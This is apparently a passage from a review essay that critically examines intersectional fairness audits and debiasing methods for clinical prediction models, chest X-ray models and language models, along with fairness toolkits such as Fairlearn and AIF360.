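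Copies of surgery patients in the test set could account for both discrepancies. This explanation is uncertain, because raising surgery patients to half of the cohort would have produced a larger test set, of about 1,260. With copies, the same person could appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the model look better than it is. Copies would also make the audit look more precise without adding any new people. If half of the test records came from surgery patients, the margin of error would appear to fall from 19 points to 12. The code is public, so anyone with access to All of Us could check for copies.

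### Why the u-values were near zero

Souligne and Subbian then ran the third component with 200 shuffles and got u-values near zero. They concluded that the disparities were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The raw gap doesn't support that conclusion. If the shuffled gaps average about 17 points, a real gap of 33 points exceeds most of them by more than 10 points. A u-value for the maximum gap, calculated from the raw true positive rates, would be roughly 0.8.

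The two results differ because the third component uses estimated probabilities instead of the raw rates. Suppose 50 white men have no flag and an estimated 20% chance of surgery each, but 20 of them had surgery. The first component counts 20 missed cases. The third adds up the probabilities and counts 10. If the second model underestimates white men's chance of surgery, the imputed outcomes hide missed cases that an audit is supposed to detect.

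Souligne and Subbian warn against relying on the low u-values. They explain that when group and outcome are only weakly related, u-values move toward zero whatever the model is like, so a low value doesn't prove fairness. They think this may have happened with the glaucoma data, and they recommend reading u-values together with the ordinary gaps. Yet they also write that, given the covariates, all groups were equally likely to get a correct prediction, which by their own reasoning they can't conclude from the low values.

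The raw rates are therefore the better evidence, and they suggest that the model missed more white men than white women. A new test set with no copied patients would show whether the difference is real.

### Bleeding after antidepressants, and stroke

Souligne and Subbian (2026) applied the toolkit to two more models in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*. They rebuilt both from published studies, again using All of Us data.

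In one study, researchers built models to predict bleeding within 90 days of taking an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. They fitted two kinds of model for each of four drugs and for all four combined. Of 12,850 patients, 667 (5.2%) had a bleed. False positive rates differed little between groups because the models rarely flagged anyone. True positive rates differed much more, and the largest gaps were between intersectional groups.

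For missed cases, the u-values for the average difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.315, which Souligne and Subbian call modest unfairness. But a value of 0.14 means that the real difference exceeded the shuffled one by more than 10 points in only 14% of shuffles. A fair model could easily produce a value that high if its groups contained few cases. The values are also too high to reject unfairness under Wastvedt and colleagues' test, so they don't settle whether the models are fair. The u-values for the maximum difference were higher for every group of patients except those on sertraline, but the confidence intervals for the groups' error rates overlapped heavily.

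There were too few cases to learn much more. Of the patients taking citalopram, 481 were Black, and about a quarter of all patients on the drug were men. If the same share of Black patients were men and they bled at the average rate, about six Black men would have had a bleed in the full data, before any was set aside for testing. At that rate, about two of the 43 Asian patients would have had one. In a group that small, one missed case could change the true positive rate by 50 percentage points or more.

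The stroke model was a harder test for the toolkit because the model's developers had already tried to make it fair. It predicts strokes within two years among people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The developers tuned it to reduce differences in AUROC between groups and gave each group its own cutoff. They trained it on 8,777 patients from six states and tested it on 2,383 from five others, where more of the patients were Black.

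| | By race | By gender | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 9.4 points |
| Gap in false positive rate | 10.1 points | 1.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Gap in selection rate | 13.1 points | 1.5 points | 13.8 points |

The intersectional gap in true positive rates is about three times the larger single-axis gap, and Souligne and Subbian present this as a disparity that single-axis audits obscure. But the test set had only 353 patients with a stroke. If strokes were equally common in all four groups and the model found 60% of them in each, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 12 points. The observed gap is smaller, and in this case the u-values near zero agree with the raw figures. For false positives and selection rates, the audit by race had already found almost everything the intersectional audit did.

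### Whether anyone can intervene on race or gender

Souligne and Subbian describe their third component as an intervention on group membership, and ask how error rates would vary if everyone were assigned a group at random. Many researchers who study causation reject such questions because a patient's race, unlike her medication, can't be changed while the rest of her life stays the same. Wastvedt and colleagues avoid the problem by using the absence of treatment as their counterfactual. They note that it is hard to justify the assumptions needed for causal claims about race or gender, which are socially constructed.

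People who hold the structural view would add that the covariates are part of the problem. Suppose doctors referred Black women to the kidney hospital late, so their records contain fewer test results and the model misses more of them as a result. An audit that tests whether group membership makes any further difference with the records held fixed may find none. The auditors would then attribute the misses to the covariates, although racism and sexism had affected them.

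Souligne and Subbian partly accept the objection. They acknowledge that people cannot usually change group, and they describe the u-values as diagnostics of a model, not causal effects. Shuffling labels is also harmless, because it tests whether errors are associated with groups without assuming that anyone could change race. The objection is stronger against their follow-up's conclusion that the disparities probably come from relationships among covariates "rather than direct model discrimination". That distinction may help a developer choose a remedy, but it makes no difference to a patient whose stroke the model failed to predict.

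### Chest X-rays

Image collections are often large enough to avoid the shortage of cases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited CheXzero, a model trained to read chest X-rays from images paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels. The audit used five public collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Two of these, MIMIC from Boston (357,167 images) and CheXpert from Stanford (223,458 images), recorded race.

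In MIMIC, the model labeled sick patients' X-rays as having no finding more often for women than for men, for Black patients than for other patients, and for people aged 18 to 40 than for older people. The rate was even higher for Black women. This result wasn't mathematically guaranteed, because another group could have fared worst, as white men did in the glaucoma study. Small numbers are also an unlikely explanation, because there were more than 55,000 images of Black patients. Of the audits described here, this one gives the best support for the claim that disadvantages combine in a clinical model.

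The study's most prominent intersectional figure, a gap of about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, is weaker evidence. Both groups are women, so the gap reflects age and doesn't show that age and sex combine.

Yang and colleagues also found that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. A single cutoff produces this pattern if the model tends to give one group lower disease scores than another, so part of the disparity may come from where the cutoff falls. If so, moving it for young patients would find more disease but also cause more false alarms. In the preprint of the same title, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) add that CheXzero was trained on MIMIC, so the MIMIC results may not carry over to new patients.

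The researchers next compared the model with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model was at least as accurate overall, but its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women. For one condition, an enlarged space between the lungs, they report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this last comparison.

That number greatly overstates the evidence. Across all of CheXpert, about 5% of images show Black patients and 41% show women. If the 666 images are typical, only about 15 of them show Black women, and fewer show Black women with the condition. The tiny p-value almost certainly comes from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists. More resamples would make it even smaller, even though the number of patients would be the same.

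The audit also tested whether the model could distinguish the groups. The researchers trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal representation of 480 images and asked the radiologists to identify the same groups by eye. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and Black women with 0.83, while the radiologists did little better than chance on race. Leaving race out of the input would therefore not stop such a model from treating Black women differently. The result doesn't show that the model uses this information to detect disease.

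An earlier study cited in the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* also found that conventional chest X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in women, Black patients and people with poor access to care, and most often in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups.

### Advance care planning

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited two models at Stanford that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors there wanted to use the models to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for end-of-life care. One model came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's record software, and Stanford built the other.

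The audit covered primary care, cancer inpatients and general hospital medicine. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. A "no" counted as a case.

Epic's model flagged 28 of the 105 cases (27%) among cancer inpatients. The audit found no difference by sex. But the model flagged 2 of 22 cases among patients recorded as Hispanic with race "Other", and none of the 13 cases among men in that group.

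Adding sex contributed little to this finding. The model flagged two of the nine women in the group, and if sex made no difference, both flags would go to women about 16% of the time. An audit by ethnicity and race had already found the problem.

The result for the 13 men also looks more certain than it is. Lu and colleagues calculated their interval with the bootstrap, but resampling 13 missed cases can only produce missed cases, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An exact calculation gives 0% to 25%, which overlaps the interval of 18% to 34% for all patients. Some people appear more than once in the data because they returned to hospital, so there may have been fewer than 13 men. Two oncologists supplied all the answers.

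Calibration gives firmer evidence about the group as a whole, because it uses every patient's predicted risk and not only whether the model flagged them. For the 30 Hispanic patients recorded as "Other", the model's risks added up to 3.2 expected deaths, while the doctors identified 22 cases, a ratio of 6.9 compared with 3.0 for all cancer inpatients. Within the group, the ratio was 9.0 for men and 5.2 for women, but the intervals overlap slightly. Age may account for some of this, since the model also badly underestimated risk for patients in their thirties.

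Lu and colleagues report that both models had lower true positive rates for these Hispanic men. For the Stanford model, the finding rests on two patients in general hospital medicine, both of whom it missed. The clearest intersectional result in that setting was for non-Hispanic white women. Epic's model gave an expected count of 9 cases among 64 of them, but the doctors identified 33, which is 3.7 times as many, compared with 2.5 times overall. An auditor who checked only groups known to face several disadvantages would not have found this.

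The audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time per setting, spread over eight to ten months. All ten clinicians and program leaders who answered a survey afterwards said subgroup results would affect whether they used a model. Eight named poor demographic data as an obstacle to routine audits.

### Language models and patients who differ only in description

An experimenter testing a language model can change the patient's stated race or sex and keep everything else in the case the same, which is impossible with a real patient. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They wrote eight versions of each of 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology*, describing the patient as an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white man or woman.

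They gave the cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model received every case with a written description of the images and again with the images. In each format, it answered three different prompts three times each, for a total of 123,552 answers across the models. Radiologists judged whether each diagnosis was right.

Horiuchi and colleagues compared races within each sex and sexes within each race. Ten of the 216 comparisons by race and four of the 72 by sex were significant at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that the models showed racial and sex bias, and note that Black patients fared worse in four of the ten significant racial differences.

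Chance alone would produce almost exactly these numbers. Even if race and sex had no effect on the models' outputs, a 5% threshold would yield about 10.8 significant comparisons by race and 3.6 by sex. Horiuchi and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons because they wanted to avoid overlooking possible biases, and they acknowledge that they may have overestimated bias as a result.

Six of the ten racial differences occurred in one condition, where the models received images of patients described as women and the simplest prompt. This clustering may not reflect a real pattern, because racial comparisons that share the same model, input, prompt and sex are not independent. If one race happens to score low, it can score significantly lower than several others at once. The study had 36 such sets of comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least one significant difference in about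 seven sets, and five sets had one or more.

The same problem weakens the evidence for Horiuchi and colleagues' suggestion that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias. The simplest prompt produced ten significant differences, a prompt asking the model to repeat its diagnosis and reconcile the answers produced four, and a prompt asking it to think step by step produced none. With 96 comparisons for each prompt, chance would give an average of 4.8 significant differences per prompt, and the observed average is 4.7. Because significant results tend to come in clusters, ten for one prompt and none for another is weak evidence that the prompts differ.

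The differences in accuracy were also small. For a single model, input and prompt, the largest gap among the eight identities was 3.6 percentage points, between white women (57.8%) and white men (54.2%) when Gemini worked from written descriptions.

The study can't rule out bias in other uses. The puzzles had been online for years and were probably in the models' training data, so a model might recall the answer whatever the patient's identity. Diagnosis is also only one of the tasks a doctor might give a model, and a model that diagnoses every group equally well could still recommend different care for different groups. Horiuchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' medical recommendations varied with a patient's described race, sex or social position, including one by Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025).

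Changing a word in a case description tests how a model responds to that word. It doesn't test how race and sex affect a real patient's record, for example through a late referral or a symptom the doctor didn't write down. A hospital that wanted to know how well a language model served Black women would also have to test it on Black women's records.

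## Whether training for intersectional groups makes a model fairer to patients

A developer whose model works poorly for Black women can adjust it for race and sex separately (marginal debiasing) or for combined groups of race and sex (intersectional debiasing). Combined groups are smaller and harder to measure, so intersectional debiasing is worthwhile only if marginal debiasing leaves some bias in place. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, compared the two methods at a pair of Boston hospitals.

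### Predicting who will need a bed

Once an emergency doctor decides to admit a patient, the patient may wait for hours while staff find a bed. If a model predicts the admission soon after the patient arrives, staff can start looking earlier. Lett and colleagues built such models from 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019, and from 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019. They defined intersectional groups by race, ethnicity and gender.

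They tried two corrections. Multicalibration adjusts a finished model's predictions until they match observed frequencies in every chosen group. Fairness-oriented multiobjective optimization (FOMO) trains many versions of a model, giving patients different weights in each, and searches for the best trade-offs between overall accuracy and a low false negative rate in the worst-served group. The researchers targeted false negatives because they thought that wrongly sending a patient home could do more harm than an unnecessary admission.

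They repeated every experiment 100 times, each time splitting the records at random into one half for training and one for testing. The table shows averages across the intersectional groups. Calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed risk, so an error of 0.083 is 8.3 percentage points.

| | No debiasing | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adult hospital | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
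| Calibration error, children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, adult hospital | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate, children's hospital | 10.8% | – | 10.2% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, with the AUROC staying within about 0.01 of the original model's in every comparison. The only visible drawback was at the children's hospital, where the models trained for low false negative rates had slightly more false alarms among the patients with the highest scores.

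Intersectional debiasing did best throughout, but marginal debiasing alone achieved half of its improvement in calibration at the adult hospital and four-fifths at the children's hospital. Intersectional debiasing added another 0.9 points at the adult hospital and 0.6 points at the children's hospital.

Most of the error also remained. For Black women at the adult hospital, calibration error was 10.2 points after marginal debiasing and 8.9 after intersectional debiasing. The researchers had set the algorithm's tolerance at one point, and chance can't explain a miss that large across 27,486 visits by Black women. For false negatives, the paper reports that intersectional debiasing significantly outperformed marginal debiasing for American Indian or Alaska Native men, Asian men and women, and white women, but it doesn't list Black women among these groups.

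### How firm the improvement is

The results for the smallest groups are based on very few patients. American Indian or Alaska Native men made 170 visits to the adult hospital, and 82 ended in admission, so each test half contained about 41 admissions. Their false negative rate was 21.8% (interval 16.5% to 28.9%) with marginal debiasing and 20.6% (14.1% to 27.1%) with intersectional debiasing. That difference is about half a patient, and the intervals mostly overlap.

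At the children's hospital, the researchers report a significant improvement for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys, from 13.4% to 10.3% (P = 0.02). According to the supplement by Lett and colleagues, these boys made 19 visits, 10 of which ended in admission. Each test half had about five admissions, so missing one changes the rate by about 20 percentage points.

A P value of 0.02 is possible with so few children because the tests compared methods across the 100 splits of the same records. If one method beat another in 70 of 100 splits, a simple sign test would give a P value below 0.001. As with the resamples in the chest X-ray study, more splits would lower the P value without adding any patients. The P values therefore show that the ranking of the methods holds when the same records are split differently, but they give little evidence that it would hold at another hospital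 or in another year.

The study also included only groups that made up at least 0.1% of visits. At the children's hospital the threshold was 22 visits, which excludes every group of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander children. It should also have excluded the American Indian boys. In the adult data, the five racial and ethnic groups account for all 160,016 visits, so the analysis includes nobody whose race or ethnicity was recorded as "other" or unknown.

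The comparison with the uncorrected model may overstate the benefit of accounting for groups. Multicalibration also corrects calibration errors that affect all patients alike, and the study did not include a model recalibrated only for patients as a whole. Comparing marginal with intersectional debiasing is a better test, because both use the same kind of correction.

The results also depend on the tolerance chosen. The algorithm left the models unchanged when Lett and colleagues loosened the tolerance to ten points. With a very strict tolerance, some models fitted chance patterns in the training half of the data and became less well calibrated for intersectional groups in the test half.

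For large groups at these two hospitals, intersectional debiasing brought predictions somewhat closer to the records than marginal debiasing did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What the records teach a calibrated model

Predictions that match the records more closely are better for patients only if the records are right. The supplement gives the share of adult visits that ended in admission.

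| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36% | 42% | 39% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 27% | 48% | 36% |
| Asian | 29% | 43% | 35% |
| Black | 11% | 18% | 14% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 10% | 20% | 14% |

A perfectly calibrated model would give white men an average risk of 42% and Black women an average risk of 11%. Some of that difference may be appropriate. Admitted patients were on average 12 years older than those doctors sent home, so a younger group would have fewer admissions. But if doctors also sent home some Black women who needed a bed, a model calibrated to the records would treat those decisions as correct.

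Lett and colleagues rejected demographic parity because, given the differences in the table, equal predicted rates would depart substantially from actual admissions. They preferred to equalize calibration or error rates.

This is a good reason when the model is used for planning beds. Staff need to know what the doctors will decide, and a model that predicted equal rates would lead them to reserve beds for patients who never came. The reason is much weaker if a hospital shows the same score to the doctors as advice on whom to admit, because past decisions would then become the standard for new ones.

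A hypothetical example shows how much an audit can miss. Suppose 1,000 Black women and 1,000 white men arrive at a hospital with the same mix of illnesses, and doctors send home a third of the Black women who need a bed but very few of the white men who do.

| | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a bed | 300 | 300 |
| Admitted by doctors | 200 | 290 |
| Flagged by the model | 180 | 261 |
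| Missed, as a share of recorded admissions | 10% | 10% |
| Missed, as a share of those who needed a bed | 40% | 13% |

The audit would find equal false negative rates, and the model could also be perfectly calibrated. Intersectional debiasing could even make the model less fair to patients in this case. If doctors undertreat Black women in particular, a model calibrated for Black women as a group reproduces that pattern exactly, while a model adjusted only for race and sex separately partly averages it out.

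Two of the researchers, Lett and La Cava, had argued in 2023 that work on fairness concentrates too much on fitting models. In this study, they and their co-authors treat race, ethnicity and gender as imperfect proxies for racism, sexism and barriers to care, but they don't scrutinize the recorded admission in the same way.

### Evidence that the recorded decisions are biased

Three of the same researchers later looked for bias in admissions at the children's hospital. Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, analysed 339,400 visits from 2019 to 2024, matching Black children's visits with similar visits by white children. Before any adjustment, Black children's odds of admission were 0.44 times those of white children. After the researchers accounted for about 300 variables, including symptoms, vital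 signs, diagnoses, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation, the ratio was 0.77. At that ratio, if doctors admitted 25% of white children with a certain profile, they would admit about 20% of comparable Black children.

Part of the difference arose at triage, where a nurse scores each patient's urgency. Black children had lower odds than white children of getting an "emergent" score (odds ratio 0.70) and, among children with that score, lower odds of admission (0.86). The differences shrank as vital signs became more abnormal, which fits the idea that they come from judgment calls in borderline cases. A model the researchers trained on the data reflected the pattern by counting a non-urgent score more heavily against Black and Hispanic children.

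None of this proves that doctors wrongly sent Black children home. White children may have been sicker in ways not shown in the records, or doctors may have admitted some of them unnecessarily. But the ratio of 0.77 could also understate bias, because it is adjusted for a triage score that may be biased.

A study of a larger set of hospitals, *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), gives reason to suspect that triage scores are biased. Across 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments, Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent scores than white patients, yet doctors then evaluated them more intensively for the same main symptoms. One explanation is that the scores understated how ill they were. Admission models commonly use triage scores as an input, so such an error could enter a model through its inputs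 as well as its outcome.

The admission rates also depend heavily on which visits a researcher keeps. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used 376,211 visits to the same adult hospital over the same years. Of these, 43.4% of white patients' visits and 28.6% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. The rate for Black patients is about twice the 14% in the debiasing study, so a model calibrated to these data would predict a much higher risk for them.

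Licoppe and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one with race as an input and one without. Both were 76.8% accurate overall. Adding race reduced the true positive rate from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients, while the rate for white patients rose slightly. Among 7,113 admissions of Black patients, the version with race missed about 735 more positive cases. It also raised about 774 fewer false alarms for Black patients, so its accuracy for them hardly changed.

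This complicates multicalibration, which requires a patient's group to adjust the prediction. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more suitable for auditing a model than for making predictions, though they acknowledge that researchers still disagree. They also object that the debiasing study did not examine how disparities in a model affect who gets admitted.

### Combining several corrections

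Bias can enter a model at several stages, so combining several corrections might work better than using one. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) built a toolkit to test this. It offers a dozen methods, which change the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. It applies them alone and in combination, with seven types of model, and compares the results across groups defined by race and gender.

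The researchers first gave each of several artificial datasets one kind of bias and tested the method designed to correct it. On average, single methods reduced the equalized-odds gap, which reflects differences in true and false positive rates, by 0.018. Combinations of methods reduced it by 0.033 and lowered the AUROC by 0.013. This test was easier than real use, because a hospital doesn't know in advance which biases its data contain.

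Real patients were harder. Souligne and colleagues predicted strokes in the same atrial fibrillation data that the FairLogue audit had used.

| | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized-odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in AUROC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

About three-quarters of the attempts to narrow the gap failed. On average the corrections widened it, and combinations widened it more than twice as much as single methods. Souligne and colleagues conclude that developers should test many combinations and keep the ones that work. Their best result came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Reweighting the data and then training on balanced samples cut the model's gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while its AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.813.

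That success is less impressive than it looks, because the random forest had the smallest gap of the seven models before any correction, and the researchers singled out this combination after seeing how all of them performed. With so many attempts, some will look good by luck, so a hospital would need to check this combination on new patients.

Some of the figures are also hard to believe. The uncorrected decision tree has a gap of 1.000, which would normally mean that it found every stroke in one group and none in another. With 353 strokes in the test set, each of the four groups should have had at least about 50, and no ordinary model performs that unevenly. Gaps of exactly 0.500 and 1.000 suggest that the calculation included a group with only a handful of strokes. For another type of model, the support vector machine, the paper reports that a combination reduced the gap by 0.362, but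 lists the original gap as only 0.174.

### Retraining on groups of equal size

Another idea is to train the model on equal numbers of patients from every group. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Demographic Balance* with a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Using data from the same adult hospital in Boston, they trained it on 17,883 stays, 12% of which ended in death, and tested it on 4,400 more.

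They then divided patients into 30 groups by ethnicity (five categories), gender (two) and type of insurance (three). They cut every group in the training data down to the size of the smallest and used this balanced set to retrain only the last part of the network. The rest of the network stayed as it was after training on all the patients.

Balancing discards much of the data. The smallest group in the test set had nine patients. If it was equally rare in the training data, the balanced set contained roughly 1,100 of the 17,883 stays and perhaps 130 deaths.

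The retrained model's false positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and from about 23% to 18% for the other two insurance categories. True positive rates stayed at around 80% or higher in all three categories.

Al Noman and colleagues then audited the retrained model across the 30 groups. The model identified 81% of deaths among Black patients overall. Among Black women on Medicare it identified 17 of 18 deaths (94%), but among Black women with "other" insurance it identified only 2 of 5 (40%). The researchers warn that the 40% figure is imprecise. By their method for calculating intervals, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 77%. Half of the 30 groups had five deaths or fewer.

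False positive rates are more reliable here, because most patients survived. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", the rate ranged from 21% to 37% across four of the larger groups. Both groups on Medicare had higher rates than both groups with "other" insurance, whatever the patients' gender. An audit by insurance alone would also have found a higher rate for Medicare patients.

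The study reports results for the 30 groups only from the retrained model, not the original, so it can't show whether balancing helped Black women or any other intersectional group.

Al Noman and colleagues also tested reweighting for comparison, and it failed badly. The reweighted model found only about 15% to 45% of deaths across the ethnic groups, the fewest of any model, whereas the original model had found most of them. Its accuracy stayed high and its false positive rates fell close to zero in every group, so a comparison based only on false positives would have rated it the fairest.

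### Equalizing by making some groups worse off

Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups by making results worse for all of them. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). A developer can close a gap by improving results for the disadvantaged group, worsening them for everyone else, or doing some of each. Most fairness measures are based only on the difference between groups, so all three approaches score equally well.

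Mittelstadt and colleagues object most strongly to making a model worse for one group when this doesn't help the group that is behind. In cancer screening, missing more tumours in one group so that its rate matches another's harms patients without helping anyone. They add that this practice shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and wastes a chance to reduce real inequality. They consider arguments in its favour, such as that equality has value in itself, but conclude that developers rarely collect the evidence they would need to justify it.

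Other methods also carry this risk. In a large study of clinical models summarized by Pfohl (2020), penalizing differences between groups made predictions worse and introduced differences in calibration between the groups. In the FairSelect study, the tables of best results list the gaps but no true positive rates, so a reader can't tell whether a smaller gap means that the model found more strokes in the neglected group or fewer in the others. A model that never flagged anyone would have a gap of zero and be 85% accurate in the FairSelect test set.

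Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. The kidney hospital could require its model to find at least 80% of cases in every intersectional group. It would then have to raise the rate for Black women and white men from 50% to at least 80%, but could leave the other two groups at 90%. Himmelreich and colleagues similarly propose testing whether a model is good enough for each group.

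Lett and colleagues chose FOMO partly to avoid levelling down, since it rewards better results for the worst-served group without rewarding harm to the others. But improving the worst result can still mean finding fewer cases overall. If the kidney model went from finding 50%, 90%, 90% and 50% of cases in the four groups to finding 60% in every group, its worst result would improve by ten points, but it would find 240 of the 400 patients instead of 280. FOMO guards against this by also rewarding overall accuracy, so the outcome depends on how the developers balance the two aims.

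Improving results for one group can also harm others. The simplest way to find more cases is to flag more people, and some of the extra flags will be false alarms. Lett and colleagues point out that false alarms in an emergency department add to overcrowding, which harms everyone who is waiting. If beds are scarce, a hospital may be unable to help one group without making another wait longer. Choosing which group to prioritize is different from making a group worse off without benefiting anyone.

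### Whether patients' health improved

All of these studies tested models on old records or artificial data rather than in trials, and none measured whether a corrected model changed anyone's care or health. Al Noman and colleagues write that the clinical benefit of their method remains unproven. Lett and colleagues say that future studies with new patients should involve the community in choosing which measures of fairness matter.

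Intersectional debiasing lowered the admission model's average false negative rate at the adult hospital by 1.7 percentage points. If each extra admission the model catches saved that patient three hours of waiting for a bed, the average saving would be about three minutes per admitted patient. At the children's hospital, Coggan and colleagues found that Black children waited 20 minutes longer than comparable white children to leave the emergency department after a doctor had decided to admit them.

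A trial could randomly assign each week to the corrected or the original model and record waiting times, return visits and deaths in each intersectional group. Return visits would be especially useful because they could reveal patients whom doctors sent home too soon but who appear in the admission records as correctly discharged.

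## Whether practical tools are missing

Health researchers often complain that there are too few tools for auditing or correcting a hospital's model. Souligne and Subbian gave this as a reason for building FairLogue. They consider earlier work on intersectional fairness in medicine useful but limited, partly by "the lack of practical implementations". They write that free toolkits for measuring fairness, such as Fairlearn, AIF360 and Aequitas, mostly compare groups on one attribute and "do not natively support" comparisons on several at once.

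Similar complaints predate FairLogue and extend beyond software. Ghasemi, Majdzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Intersectionality in designing and implementing health interventions*, looked for health programs whose designers had explicitly used the theory. They found four among 2,677 records, including one in which peer mentors supported homeless women. They suggested that user-friendly tools might help researchers and policymakers do more.

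The complaint that practical tools are missing can mean that nobody has written the software, which a programmer could fix. It can also mean that the software exists but hospitals lack the data or staff to use it easily, in which case more software won't help much. Or it can mean that no software can do everything the theory requires, because the theory also requires changes in who holds power.

### What free software already does

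Fairlearn is a free Python library. The user supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers and a column for each protected attribute. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, a page of the official documentation, shows how a few lines of code produce the true positive rate, or any other measure, for every combination of the attributes. An older page, Fairlearn's *Assessment*, shows the same feature around version 0.5.0, years before FairLogue appeared, so Souligne and Subbian's description is wrong about Fairlearn.

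Fairlearn can also compare groups within bands of another characteristic. The kidney hospital might compare Black women with white men whose kidneys were equally damaged at their first visit. The documentation advises caution with this feature, because past discrimination may have influenced which band a person is in. If doctors referred Black women late, comparing patients at the same stage of disease would hide the delay.

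AIF360, a toolkit from IBM, includes several methods from the subgroup view, including subgroup fairness, differential fairness and a "bias scan" that searches combinations of characteristics for badly treated groups. It also implements the game between a Learner and an Auditor that Kearns and colleagues designed, and can apply it to false positives, false negatives or selection rates. This implementation defines groups by linear functions of the protected attributes, so a user would have to add a column for each combination to be sure of catching a pattern like the kidney model's.

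Another function in AIF360 accepts any number of protected attributes. It uses Islam and colleagues' differential fairness measure to calculate how much more unfair a model's predictions are than the data it learned from. This can catch a model that exaggerates an existing disparity, but if doctors had undertreated Black women and the model copied those decisions exactly, the measured increase would be zero.

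Even a tool that handles only one attribute can compare intersectional groups if the user first joins two columns, so that each patient has a single label such as "Black woman". This works in Aequitas, and FairLogue's observational component forms its groups the same way. Packages also exist for multicalibration, including MCGrad.

| | Work with combined groups | Clinical example | Small groups |
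|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Calculates any chosen measure for every combination | Simulated psychiatric diagnoses | Marks empty groups and advises users to print group sizes |
| AIF360 | Measures differential fairness, searches for badly treated groups and retrains models | Use of medical care, from a national survey | Smooths rates, or weights groups by size |
| FairLogue | Calculates gaps, adjusts for treatment and compares results with shuffled labels | Glaucoma surgery, bleeding and stroke, from real records | Lets users leave out groups below a chosen size |

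### Misreading the output

Researchers who have the software can still misread its results. The example in Fairlearn's documentation uses two attributes to divide 18 records into six groups. The true positive rate is 50% overall but ranges from 0% to 100% across the groups. The documentation warns that such figures are noisy in small groups and strongly recommends printing the number of people in each group alongside them.

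Group size can still mislead, because few people in a group may have the outcome. The group at 100% and the two groups at 0% each have two members, only one of whom has the outcome. FairLogue's size limit has the same weakness. In the glaucoma study, Souligne and Subbian left out groups with fewer than 20 patients. In the whole cohort, 18.7% of patients had surgery. At that rate, a group of 20 would be included with only about four surgery patients, and each missed case would lower its true positive rate by 25 percentage points. Auditors should also report how many patients in each group have the outcome.

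The psychiatric tutorial by Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom, part of Fairlearn's documentation, shows how easily even careful users can go wrong. A model has to distinguish simulated patients with schizophrenia from those with an affective disorder such as depression, and the tutorial measures how often it wrongly diagnoses schizophrenia. The researchers then remove race from the model's inputs and measure again. They report only rates, but precisely enough to recover the counts.

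| Wrongly labeled schizophrenic | With race as an input | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 28.0% (7 of 25) | 28.0% (7 of 25) |
| Black women | 7.7% (6 of 78) | 7.7% (6 of 78) |
| White men | 5.4% (4 of 74) | 4.1% (3 of 74) |
| White women | 3.7% (4 of 107) | 2.8% (3 of 107) |

The example shows clearly why intersectional audits matter, because an audit by race alone would put the rate for Black patients at 12.6% and hide the large difference between Black men and Black women. The tutorial then divides the rate for Black men by the rate for white men. This ratio is 5.2 with race as an input and 6.9 without it, and the tutorial treats the increase as a sign that removing race made the model less fair to Black men.

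But the model made the same number of errors on Black men as before, and the ratio rose only because it mislabeled one fewer white man. The original ratio is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 16 by the usual formula. The tutorial is right that removing race didn't help Black men, but wrong to suggest that it harmed them.

### What a hospital needs besides the code

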